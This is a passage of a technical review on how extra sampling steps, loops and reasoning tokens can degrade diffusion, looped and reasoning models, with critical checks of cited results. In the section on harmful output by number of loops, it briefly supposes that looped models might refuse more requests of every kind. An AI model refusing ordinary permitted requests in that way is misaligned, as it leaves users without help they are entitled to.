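Sabour, Fidler and Kreis (2025), in *Align Your Flow*, proved that this kind of accumulation can happen however accurate the model is. Their theorem assumes that the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation c in every direction. For any δ > 0, there exists an imperfect consistency model with two properties:

- Its mean squared difference from the ideal model is below δ at every noise level.
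- There is some number N such that increasing the number of sampling steps beyond N increases the Wasserstein-2 distance between the samples and the data. (This is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances.)

The proof constructs such a model by replacing c in the numerator of the ideal jump with c + tε, where ε is a small positive number. The error is largest for pure noise and disappears at t = 0, because a consistency model has to return a clean picture unchanged. If one step goes from t to s, the variance changes as follows:

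Var(s) = s² + (1 − s)²(c + tε)² · Var(t) / (t² + (1 − t)²c²)

With equally spaced steps, the final variance grows without limit as the number of steps goes to infinity.

The theorem doesn't show that every imperfect consistency model gets worse, or that N is small. It doesn't cover real pictures either, which are not Gaussian. Sabour and colleagues nevertheless describe the decline as inevitable, which goes further than a "there exists" result allows. The same formula can be used to compare three models that are all 2% too large at t = 1 but differ at lower noise levels. These are the standard deviations of their outputs with equally spaced jumps, where the correct value is 0.5:

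| Jumps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% too large | 0.5100 | 0.5121 | 0.5186 | 0.5296 | 0.5482 |
| Error proportional to t (the model in the proof) | 0.5100 | 0.5070 | 0.5071 | 0.5077 | 0.5089 |
| Error proportional to t³ | 0.5100 | 0.5033 | 0.5016 | 0.5010 | 0.5007 |

For the model in the proof, Sabour and colleagues report that two steps are best when c is 0.5. Two steps are also best in the table, but four are almost as good, and even 16 give a better result than one. With more steps, the error eventually grows without limit, but slowly.

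The model in the last row keeps improving, although it satisfies the theorem's accuracy condition just as well. Whether a model keeps improving depends on how accurate it is at low noise levels, where the fresh noise no longer covers old errors.

Evidence from trained models is mixed on whether extra steps make outputs worse or merely stop helping. On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, Sabour and colleagues found that consistency models' outputs got worse after only a few steps. *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead cites several studies in which a second step helped considerably and later steps helped very little.

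Their theory fits that plateau. If ε measures the model's error and R is the largest size of a data point, they bound the Wasserstein-2 distance by about ε · log(R³/ε²) for one step and ε · log(R²/ε) for two. With R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the logarithms are 13.8 and 6.9, so the second step halves the bound. It is unclear from the analysis whether a third step would help. These are upper bounds, so they can't establish that quality falls with more steps.

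More recent work has tended to avoid long runs of jumps. *StocBench* (Pfister, Holzschuh and Thuerey, August 2026) compared ways of forecasting turbulent flows, using one or two network calls for the distilled models and between 10 and 400 for the ordinary samplers. The distilled models were competitive when unobserved random forces affected the next state, but were the least accurate when the model knew the forces and the next state was fully determined. This suggests that few-step models can get the range of possible outcomes right without predicting any particular outcome precisely.

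### Flow maps

A flow map has an additional input, the noise level s at which the jump should end. It can go from t to any s on the same path, so it doesn't have to produce a clean picture and then cover it with noise again. With s = 0 it is a consistency model, and with many very short jumps it becomes an ordinary diffusion sampler. Sabour and colleagues write it as

f(x, t, s) = x + (s − t) · F(x, t, s)

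where F is the network's output. The formula multiplies any error in F by the length of the jump, so more jumps don't multiply the learned error, just as in an ODE sampler.

Sabour and colleagues trained flow maps on ImageNet by distilling a diffusion model. These are the resulting FID scores (lower is better):

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 pixels | 2.98 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
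| 512×512 pixels | 3.32 | 1.87 | 1.70 | |

Quality improved throughout, with most of the gain coming from the second step. The larger pictures were still worse than those from the original diffusion model, which scored 1.34 with 126 network calls. Flow maps also have to learn more than consistency models, which somewhat lowers their quality at a single step. A consistency model of the same size scored 3.07 on the larger pictures with one step and 2.50 with two.

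Sabour and colleagues report scores at the best settings for guidance and added noise, and the best amount of noise was lower at four steps than at two. The results therefore don't quite show the effect of adding steps alone. A user who moved to four steps but kept the two-step settings might see a smaller gain.

Heek, Hoogeboom and Salimans (2024), in *Multistep Consistency Models*, had avoided the problem in another way, by dividing the path into segments and training the network to jump only to the end of the current segment. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, this gave an FID of 1.6 with four steps and 1.4 with eight. However, each number of steps requires separate training, so users can't add steps afterwards.

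### Masked text diffusion and a rounding error

Many text-diffusion models use blanks instead of noise. The text starts as a row of blanks, the network predicts all of them at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions. With more steps, the sampler fills fewer blanks at a time, so each new word can take into account more of the words already filled in.

Early results suggested that such models, when run for thousands of steps, outperformed ordinary language models, which write one word after another. Researchers measured quality by generative perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict the text. Perplexity kept falling as they added steps, and at about 2,000 steps it dropped below a comparable ordinary model's.

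*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the generated text itself. At 50,000 steps, perplexity fell below 15, but one passage consisted largely of the word "lane". Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it scores well on perplexity.

They traced the problem to how computers store numbers. To choose a word, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and an unlikely word is chosen only if its number is extremely close to 1. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the sampler can't draw the even higher numbers required to choose the rarest words.

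More steps make this worse. When many steps remain, a blank will almost certainly stay blank in the current one, so the chance of any particular word appearing is tiny. Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the distortion. It implies that a word with a small chance p of appearing in one step actually has a chance of about

p · e^(−m/p), with m ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸

When the model assigns a word a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sampler picks it 94% as often as it should with 100 steps remaining, 30% as often with 2,000 remaining, and practically 0% as often with 50,000 remaining. Common words replace rare ones, and the text becomes monotonous.

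To test the explanation, Zheng and colleagues generated text with 2,048 steps in three ways. Entropy here measures the variety of words:

| Number format | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit limit imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Imposing the limit on otherwise precise numbers reproduced the low perplexity and the loss of variety. Each figure comes from only eight texts, but the result is convincing because the differences are large and nothing else changed. With correct sampling, the masked models had a perplexity of about 100, compared with less than 40 for ordinary models.

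There was also little reason to expect so many steps to help. In these models a token never changes once the sampler has filled it in, so a text of 1,024 tokens can change at most 1,024 times. Zheng and colleagues built an equivalent sampler that skips the steps in which nothing changes and runs up to 20 times faster.

### Correct answers that disappear during denoising

Newer text-diffusion models can solve mathematics problems, and researchers can check their answers partway through. At each step, the network predicts the whole text, including words that the sampler will blank out again, so a provisional answer is available before the final step. In one example from *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but ended with 2.

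They tested how common this is with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an openly available text-diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of problems that it answered correctly at the end and at any point along the way, with responses of 128 tokens:

| Problems | Correct at the end | Correct at some step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.5 | 80.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 27.4 | 40.2 |
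| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 20.3 | 28.1 |

On 12% of GSM8K problems, the model reached the correct answer during a run but finished with a wrong one. These negative flips show that later steps can make the output worse on particular questions.

But the right-hand column overstates how much stopping earlier could help. It counts a problem as solved if any provisional answer was correct, even if that answer was one lucky guess among several. Stopping at the right moment would also require already knowing the answer. Average accuracy generally rose with more steps, so stopping every run early would usually lower it.

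A fairer test is how much a method can recover without access to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues took a weighted vote over the provisional answers, giving much more weight to later steps. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% to 70.1%, which recovers about an eighth of the gap. With equal weights, accuracy fell to 68.0% because the early guesses were too unreliable.

Training helped more on some tasks. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping its provisional answers stable, without telling it which answers were correct. On Countdown, this raised accuracy from 21.5% to 38.6% with 128-token responses. The trained model still replaced some correct provisional answers with wrong ones.

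Other late steps are merely wasted. According to a summary in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), Li and colleagues found that the correct answer is often identifiable halfway through the steps. Their method fills in all remaining words at once when the model is confident enough, and needs up to 3.4 times fewer steps.

The findings above concern what happens within a run of fixed length. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) instead varied the total number of steps, from 128 to 1,024, on a test of factual accuracy in long answers. LLaDA-8B's score stayed at about 0.27 throughout. The proposed explanation is that LLaDA fills in text roughly from left to right, so extra steps only divide the same process more finely. A second model, Dream-7B, is less tied to that order and behaved very differently, so the plateau may be specific to LLaDA.

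### Looped networks

An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each token it produces. A looped network passes its input through the same layers several times before producing each token. This adds computation without adding parameters or making the text longer.

The largest experiment of this kind in the literature covered here is Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained them on up to 7.7 trillion tokens with at most four loops, and then ran them with up to eight. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which the base models took. OlympiadBench consists of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, which versions trained to reason took. The figures are percentages:

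| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4B | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 64.5 |
| MMLU, 2.6B | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.4B | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6B | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |

Accuracy rises steeply at first, peaks at or near the number of loops used in training and then falls. The four extra loops lowered accuracy by only two or three points on MMLU. On OlympiadBench, they lowered the larger model's accuracy by 37 points, leaving it much worse with eight loops than with two.

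One likely reason for the difference is that the reasoning models write long solutions. A slightly damaged model has thousands of chances to go wrong in a long solution, but on a multiple-choice question it only has to score the correct option highest once. If extra loops added an average of one fatal mistake per 10,000 tokens, they would ruin about 39% of 5,000-token solutions.

Scores sometimes peak before four loops. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model scored 70.3% with three loops and 64.7% with four, so it got worse within the range of loops it was trained on. But that exam has only 30 questions, and on the 2025 exam the two scores were almost equal.

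### Training a loop to keep its answer

A looped network can lose an answer it has already found if its training measured the error only after a fixed number of loops. Suppose a number starts at 0 and should reach 1 after four loops. One network adds 0.25 in every loop, so it is at exactly 1 after four loops but at 2 after eight. Another halves the remaining distance in every loop, so it is at 0.94 after four loops and 0.996 after eight. If the error is measured only after four loops, training will favor the first network, even though it overshoots when run for longer.

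Something similar happens in real looped networks. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes small models that were 100% correct at the loop where training had ended, but 22.3% correct at loop 64. Varying the stopping point during training prevented most of this collapse. When training always stopped four loops after a base number, accuracy at loop 64 was 30.0%. When it stopped anywhere from zero to eight loops after that number, accuracy was 85.6%. The average amount of training computation was the same, so the improvement must come from the variation, which requires the model to reach the answer and then keep it through any remaining loops.

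Changing the network's design can also reduce the harm from extra passes. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) tests an alternative to the usual way of adding each pass's output to what came before. In a model with 191 million parameters, eight passes raised the prediction loss by 0.454 with the usual design and by 0.060 with the new one. In a model with 374 million parameters, four passes raised it by 0.270 with the usual design and by 0.074 with the new one. The paper cites 2022 work by Bansal and colleagues on the same problem.

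A loop is safe to run indefinitely only if it has a fixed point, a state that further passes leave unchanged. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that the fixed point must attract nearby states (contraction) and be robust to changes in the network's parameters. It must also depend on the input, since otherwise every question would end in the same answer.

Training doesn't reliably produce such a loop, even with the same recipe. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested networks on adding binary numbers longer than those in training. Some looped networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, while others failed just beyond the trained range. The standard deviation across training runs was 0.087 or 0.122 for looped networks, depending on the design, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary ones. A result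 from one trained looped network, including Ouro, may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Additional loops can also help. *UpLoop* (2026) converted an ordinary language model into a looped one and trained it with up to three loops. A fourth loop raised its average score from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a version trained with four, although not every task improved. The gain is small and comes from a single extra loop, and Ouro's 1.4B reasoning model also improved slightly at its first untrained loop before declining. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a larger precedent, a 2025 language model by Geiping and colleagues that improved with further loops. The paper also gives what it describes as the first mathematical guarantees of how far a trained loop can run before extra passes become harmful.

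### Harmful output by number of loops

Zhu and colleagues also tested Ouro on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests. The models' responses became less harmful as the number of loops increased, even from five to eight loops, where accuracy on other tests was falling. Zhu and colleagues conclude that additional loops keep improving the model's safety even when its knowledge starts to decline.

This is encouraging up to four loops, because the models became safer and more capable at the same time. Beyond four, it is harder to interpret. A model that gets worse at answering questions may also get worse at helping with harmful requests, which would make its responses less harmful without improving its judgement. It might also refuse more requests of every kind. Telling these explanations apart would require giving the models harmless requests at the same numbers of loops and checking whether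 they still answered them well.

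## Overthinking: reasoning models that leave a correct answer

Reasoning models, like text-diffusion models, can reach a correct answer partway through a run and then replace it with a wrong one. Researchers call this overthinking, but they also use the word for reasoning that only wastes tokens and for accuracy that falls as the reasoning budget grows. Evidence for one of these often isn't evidence for the others.

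### Three meanings of overthinking

Suppose a model has to find 15% of 80 and reaches the right answer, 12, after 50 tokens. If it checks the calculation three more times and answers 12 after 600 tokens, it has only wasted 550 tokens. In harmful overthinking, the model instead abandons a correct answer it reached earlier in the same run, for example by deciding that the question was about a discount and answering 68.

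The remaining meaning of overthinking is a drop in average accuracy when a model has a larger token budget. For instance, a model might answer 56% of a set of questions correctly with a budget of 10,000 tokens but only 53% with 16,000. As with the averages discussed earlier, average accuracy may not fall even if some individual answers get worse.

Wasted tokens are the easiest of the three to demonstrate. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. On such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. The runs also grew from 14.7 to 28.4 model calls, and each call processed a longer history. The largest increase in the study was 42-fold.

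Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna always solved, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning.

### Asking for an answer at every step

To find out whether a model had the correct answer before it gave a wrong one, researchers need to see its answer at intermediate points. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this as follows:

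1. The model writes its full reasoning and a final answer.
2. Software splits the reasoning into steps at the line breaks.
3. For each prefix (the text up to a given step, starting with no text at all), the software adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. The model then has to complete it.
4. A small separate model extracts each answer, and the software compares it with the answer key.

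If a prefix of the reasoning gives the correct answer and the full reasoning does too, everything after the first correct prefix was unnecessary. If a prefix gives the correct answer but the full reasoning ends in a wrong one, the run counts as harmful overthinking. Caldarella and colleagues also calculate the accuracy of "ideal stopping", which means ending each run at its first correct prefix.

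Ideal stopping solves a question if any prefix gives the correct answer, so

accuracy with ideal stopping = accuracy with full reasoning + rate of harmful overthinking

The gain from ideal stopping and the rate of harmful overthinking are therefore the same number, not two separate findings.

They tested five models that answer questions about pictures, on six benchmarks, and two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1. The text-only models took GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the 2025 AIME. These are some of the results, in percent:

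| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D (diagrams) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar (general picture questions) | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| VL-Rethinker, MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
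| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

Reasoning helped the text-only models a great deal but barely helped VL-Rethinker on the image tests, where the model could usually do about as well by answering immediately. In both cases, ideal stopping, which ends the reasoning at the first point where the model would answer correctly, would apparently have added much more. That point tended to come early. On AIME, Qwen3's full reasoning averaged 372.5 steps, compared with 29.9 under ideal stopping.

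Caldarella and colleagues also measured how long a correct answer lasts. About 100 steps after the first correct prefix, the chance that the current answer was still correct had dropped to around 0.2. But reasoning about pictures averaged only about 17 steps in their comparison of stopping rules, so runs that continue for another 100 are unusual and probably concern hard questions.

### Lucky prefixes

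The main objection, which also applied to the text-diffusion models, is that ideal stopping uses the answer key and so rewards luck. Someone who knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses ten times has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being correct at least once, but only a 25% chance of being correct on the last guess. By the prefix method, this person would have reached the correct answer and then abandoned it on 69% of questions.

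A model's answers at neighbouring steps usually agree, so a run with 125 steps contains far fewer than 125 independent guesses. But a few guesses could account for the measured gain. If Qwen3 reliably answered 41% of the GPQA questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, its final accuracy would be about 56%, as in the table. With three or four independent guesses per run, ideal stopping would add between 19 and 26 points, and the measured gain was 22. Real questions don't split so neatly into these two groups, but the calculation shows that a gain of this size on a multiple-choice test needn't involve overthinking.

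AIME is better evidence. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 30 different blind guesses would include the right one only 3% of the time, but the measured gain was 33 points for both models. Still, a model partway through a problem may be comparing two or three candidate answers, and the added sentence forces it to commit to whichever one it is working on at that moment. A correct answer obtained this way isn't necessarily one the model had settled on. The exam also has only 30 questions.

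Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could use ideal stopping in practice, and they present it as a measure of what is lost. They also offer two pieces of evidence against luck. First, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple-choice questions (0.11), even though blind guesses succeed more often on the latter. This counts against blind guessing as the whole explanation. But the free-form questions may have been harder, since the two groups contain different questions and the rate was generally highest on the hardest benchmarks.

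The other is a check with VL-Rethinker on MathVision, a collection of mathematics problems with pictures. Caldarella and colleagues varied the random seed, the wording of the added sentence and the model that extracted the answers. The position of the first correct prefix correlated strongly between these versions, so it doesn't depend much on the details of the procedure. But we would also expect a strong correlation if some questions were always easy and others always out of reach. We can't tell from the correlation how many of the prefixes were correct by luck.

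A more direct test would be to look only at runs that ended in a wrong answer, choose another wrong answer to each question in advance, and count how often some prefix gave it. If those answers turned up as often as the correct one, luck would explain the result. The paper does not make this comparison.

The paper does test a rule that works without the answer key, which stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. Average accuracy was 66.5% with no early stopping, 64.3% when the rule required five steps and 63.2% when it required two. The average length fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and 5.1, respectively. The rule therefore saved a lot of computation but recovered none of the apparent gain in accuracy.

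The rate of harmful overthinking reportedly rose from 10.1% to 18.4% under early stopping with the five-step rule. This is hard to interpret because, by the formula above, accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions with at least one correct prefix. Cutting a run short can't create new correct prefixes, yet that share rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. The two rates must come from different runs or use different definitions.

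### What happens after the correct answer

The true number of lost answers is uncertain, but some runs clearly show a model abandoning a correct answer. In one example from Caldarella and colleagues, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then misread the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. In another, a model was asked which animal would become less common if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though its own explanation implied that herring would increase.

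Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, classified the errors in 4,842 harmful runs from the picture tests. It was given the last correct prefix and the full reasoning of each run, and labelled the error that came after that prefix as visual, logical or calculation. Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any benchmark. Logical errors were most common on MathVerse, where they made up more than half of the cases for four of the five models. Visual errors were most common on tests that depend more on perception, making up 73.8% of cases for one model on MathVision.

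These labels can't show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess, because no label covered that case. The judging model had to pick the best available category even in ambiguous cases, and "logical error" included any unjustified change of answer. If a model guessed correctly and then guessed again, the judge would probably have labeled that a logical error. The analysis also left out the text-only models.

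### Accuracy at larger budgets

Researchers can avoid the problem of luck with the answer key by fixing a budget in advance and scoring the answer the model gives when the budget runs out. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The software prolonged the reasoning with the "Wait" method described earlier and made the model answer at the limit. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a longer run should continue a shorter one.

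These are the accuracies in percent. The AIME set combines the exams of 2024 and 2025:

| Budget in tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, GPQA | 41.4 | 48.2 | 52.5 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 54.9 | 53.1 |
| R1, AIME | 37.8 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 53.8 | | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| s1, AIME | 33.2 | 41.8 | 44.5 | 47.1 | | 47.6 | 45.8 |

Scores in all three rows rise steeply, level off and then fall slightly. On GPQA, which has 198 questions, R1 had a net gain of about 28 correct answers between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, then a net loss of about five (2.5 points) between 10,000 and 16,000. A decline that small could be due to chance.

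The AIME decline is even less reliable. With one answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy can only change in steps of 1.7 points, and neither of the reported scores, 55.8% and 54.9%, is possible. Zhou and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for R1's decline, which is entirely below the smallest possible decline. The scores may be averages over several runs, but the paper describes a deterministic procedure and doesn't mention repeated runs.

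They also found that the best token budget depended on the problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems in five difficulty levels, R1 did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and about 7,500 on the hardest.

Adding "Wait" might confuse a model that was ready to answer. To check this, Zhou and colleagues collected 312 runs in which R1 wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy was 52.1% for runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for runs of 12,000 to 16,000, close to the 52.4% and 48.2% for forced runs. But most of the long unforced runs were on hard problems, so their lower accuracy may have nothing to do with length.

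### Checking the flip ratio

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips) and from wrong to right (positive flips) between one budget and the next. Their flip ratio divides negative flips by positive ones, and they take a ratio above 1 as a sign that further reasoning does more harm than good. On GPQA, the ratio at 10,000 tokens was 1.18, although accuracy had just gone up.

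Over any one stretch of reasoning, this would be impossible. If every problem has one answer at each budget, then

change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of problems

and a ratio above 1 means that accuracy fell. The explanation is that the two figures cover different stretches. The rise in accuracy is from 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, while the flip ratio, according to the paper's definition, counts all flips from 10,000 tokens up to 16,000. Accuracy did fall over that later stretch, so the two figures are compatible.

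Other figures are not. These are R1's flips on AIME, which should cover everything from the stated budget to 16,000 tokens:

| Starting budget | 1,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive flips | 142 | 87 | 55 | 43 | 24 | 11 |
| Negative flips | 31 | 52 | 60 | 61 | 79 | 83 |
| Ratio | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.42 | 3.29 | 7.55 |

From 8,000 tokens on, there are 18 more negative flips than positive ones. On 60 problems, that should have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but according to the same paper it rose by 1.1. The number of negative flips also grows with the starting budget, which should not happen, because the range starting at 1,000 tokens includes all the later ones. At 16,000 tokens there should be no flips left to count, but the table lists 94. The entries can't be flips at a single budget step either, because 79 answers can't change on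 a test with 60 problems.

GPQA has a similar problem. Its ratio of 0.93 at 8,000 tokens implies that accuracy should have risen at 16,000, but it fell from 54.8% to 53.1%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the AIME flips that further reasoning becomes harmful on average after about 7,000 tokens. The flip counts can't support this conclusion, and R1's accuracy on AIME kept rising until 12,000 tokens. The remaining evidence shows a plateau in accuracy with a slight decline at the end.

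### Signs that a run is going wrong

The same study looked for warning signs of a negative flip in R1's reasoning on AIME. It considered how often the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", how often its intermediate answer changed, and whether its confidence dropped, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to its tokens. Precision here is the share of alarms that were justified when the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the negative flips:

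| Warning sign | Correlation with negative flips | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation phrases | 0.71 | 64.2% |
| Changing answers | 0.78 | 71.5% |
| Falling confidence | 0.63 | 58.7% |
| All three combined | 0.82 | 76.3% |

Changing answers appears to be the best single sign of a negative flip, but a negative flip is itself a change of answer, so some of the correlation is automatic. These results also depend on the same flip data, so another study needs to confirm them.

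Zhou and colleagues also read 80 negative flips themselves. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, its writing became repetitive or unfocused. The hesitation phrases are therefore plausibly connected to the errors. But a model that writes "wait" may also be about to correct a mistake, and a quarter of the combined alarms were false.

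### Tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail

The declines on GPQA and AIME are small. Gema and colleagues found much larger ones on tasks they designed to lead a model's reasoning in the wrong direction. They tested nine models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they stated a budget in the prompt and added "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They compared average accuracy across budgets.

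In the *natural* setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. Each model answered every question five times, and Gema and colleagues ranked the five answers by length. They put the shortest answer to each question in one group, the second shortest in another, and so on, then compared the groups. Every group covers all the questions, so the group of longest answers can't consist mainly of hard questions. But an answer may still be long because the model had trouble on that attempt.

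The table shows how many of the nine models clearly got worse or better with longer reasoning, by the thresholds described earlier. The rest were flat or too noisy to classify:

| Task | Controlled: worse | Controlled: better | Natural: worse | Natural: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting grades, without examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
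| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The natural setup had 20 declines and no improvements, but the controlled setup had about as many improvements as declines, so the natural results alone can't show that longer reasoning causes errors. For example, on *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote more tokens on questions they got wrong but performed better overall at higher effort.

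In the counting task, a typical prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds several irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Another version uses snippets of Python code as distractors. Each version has 2,500 questions, with one to five distractors per question.

Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code. It declined in both setups, which is some of the best evidence that extra reasoning can do harm. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural setup. The o3 model stayed nearly perfect with mathematical distractors. With code, its accuracy improved with a larger reasoning budget but stayed below even Opus 4's reduced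 accuracy.

The simple answer often came up in the affected models' reasoning, but the models then returned to the distractors. They seemed to be trying to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible for most exam questions because they rarely include irrelevant details.

The effect of distractors depended on their content. Statements about cognitive biases, philosophy or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about two points. Gema and colleagues also wrote trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes, such as one that began like the birthday problem but only asked for the number of rooms. The models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. In the controlled setup, adding distractors to these questions tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

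**Grades.** The models had to predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from information such as study hours, sleep hours and stress level. Study time was by far the best predictor, and its correlation with the real grades was 0.73. Gema and colleagues scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

Opus 4 relied mostly on study time when it answered without reasoning, but as it reasoned more, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and R1 also got worse in the controlled setup, while Qwen3-32B improved. R1's errors should be interpreted cautiously because it sometimes gave a student's ID number as the grade, and one such mistake can dominate an average of squared errors.

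Adding 8 or 16 examples of other students with their real grades made every model more accurate, and the decline disappeared for all of them except o3-mini. The models could now look for similar students and base their predictions on them. This suggests that the predictions got worse because of what the models reasoned about when they had no data to check their theories against, and not because of the length of the reasoning alone.

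**Zebra puzzles** are logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for instance, which person lives in which house and owns which pet. Gema and colleagues took 200 puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8, from an existing benchmark. They estimated that a direct solution to the largest would take about 6,400 tokens, well within the limit of 16,000.

All nine models did worse in their longer answers in the natural setup. The shortest answers tended to work through the clues systematically, while the longest tried many arrangements and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions. But when the budget was imposed, the three Claude models and o3-mini improved overall with more reasoning, though accuracy for the two Claude 4 models rose, fell and rose again. The paper describes R1's result as a pronounced decline in one place and as noisy in another.

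The contrast suggests that most of the natural decline comes from runs that grew long because they had already gone wrong. Another explanation, from Gema and colleagues, is that a stated budget may discourage aimless exploration.

They also tried a prompt that gave a budget but told the model it didn't have to use it all. The Claude models' accuracy still fell on the counting questions with mathematical distractors, though the two Claude 4 models lost less accuracy on the grades. So the instruction to use every token explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

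Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no inverse scaling on the arithmetic benchmarks mentioned earlier (MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC). This is reassuring, but the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems even when the prompt asked for more, so the test didn't cover very long reasoning. GSM-IC includes irrelevant information, but this consists of simple facts, not puzzles a model might try to solve.

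Nine other tasks came from a competition for problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly helped on these or made no difference, so larger models and longer reasoning seem to have different weaknesses.

### Newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that irrelevant material in a prompt remains a problem, but most of them use models from 2025. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 existing tests. Distractors that closely resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. When distractors were present, accuracy also fell as models used more reasoning tokens, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to artificial counting questions.

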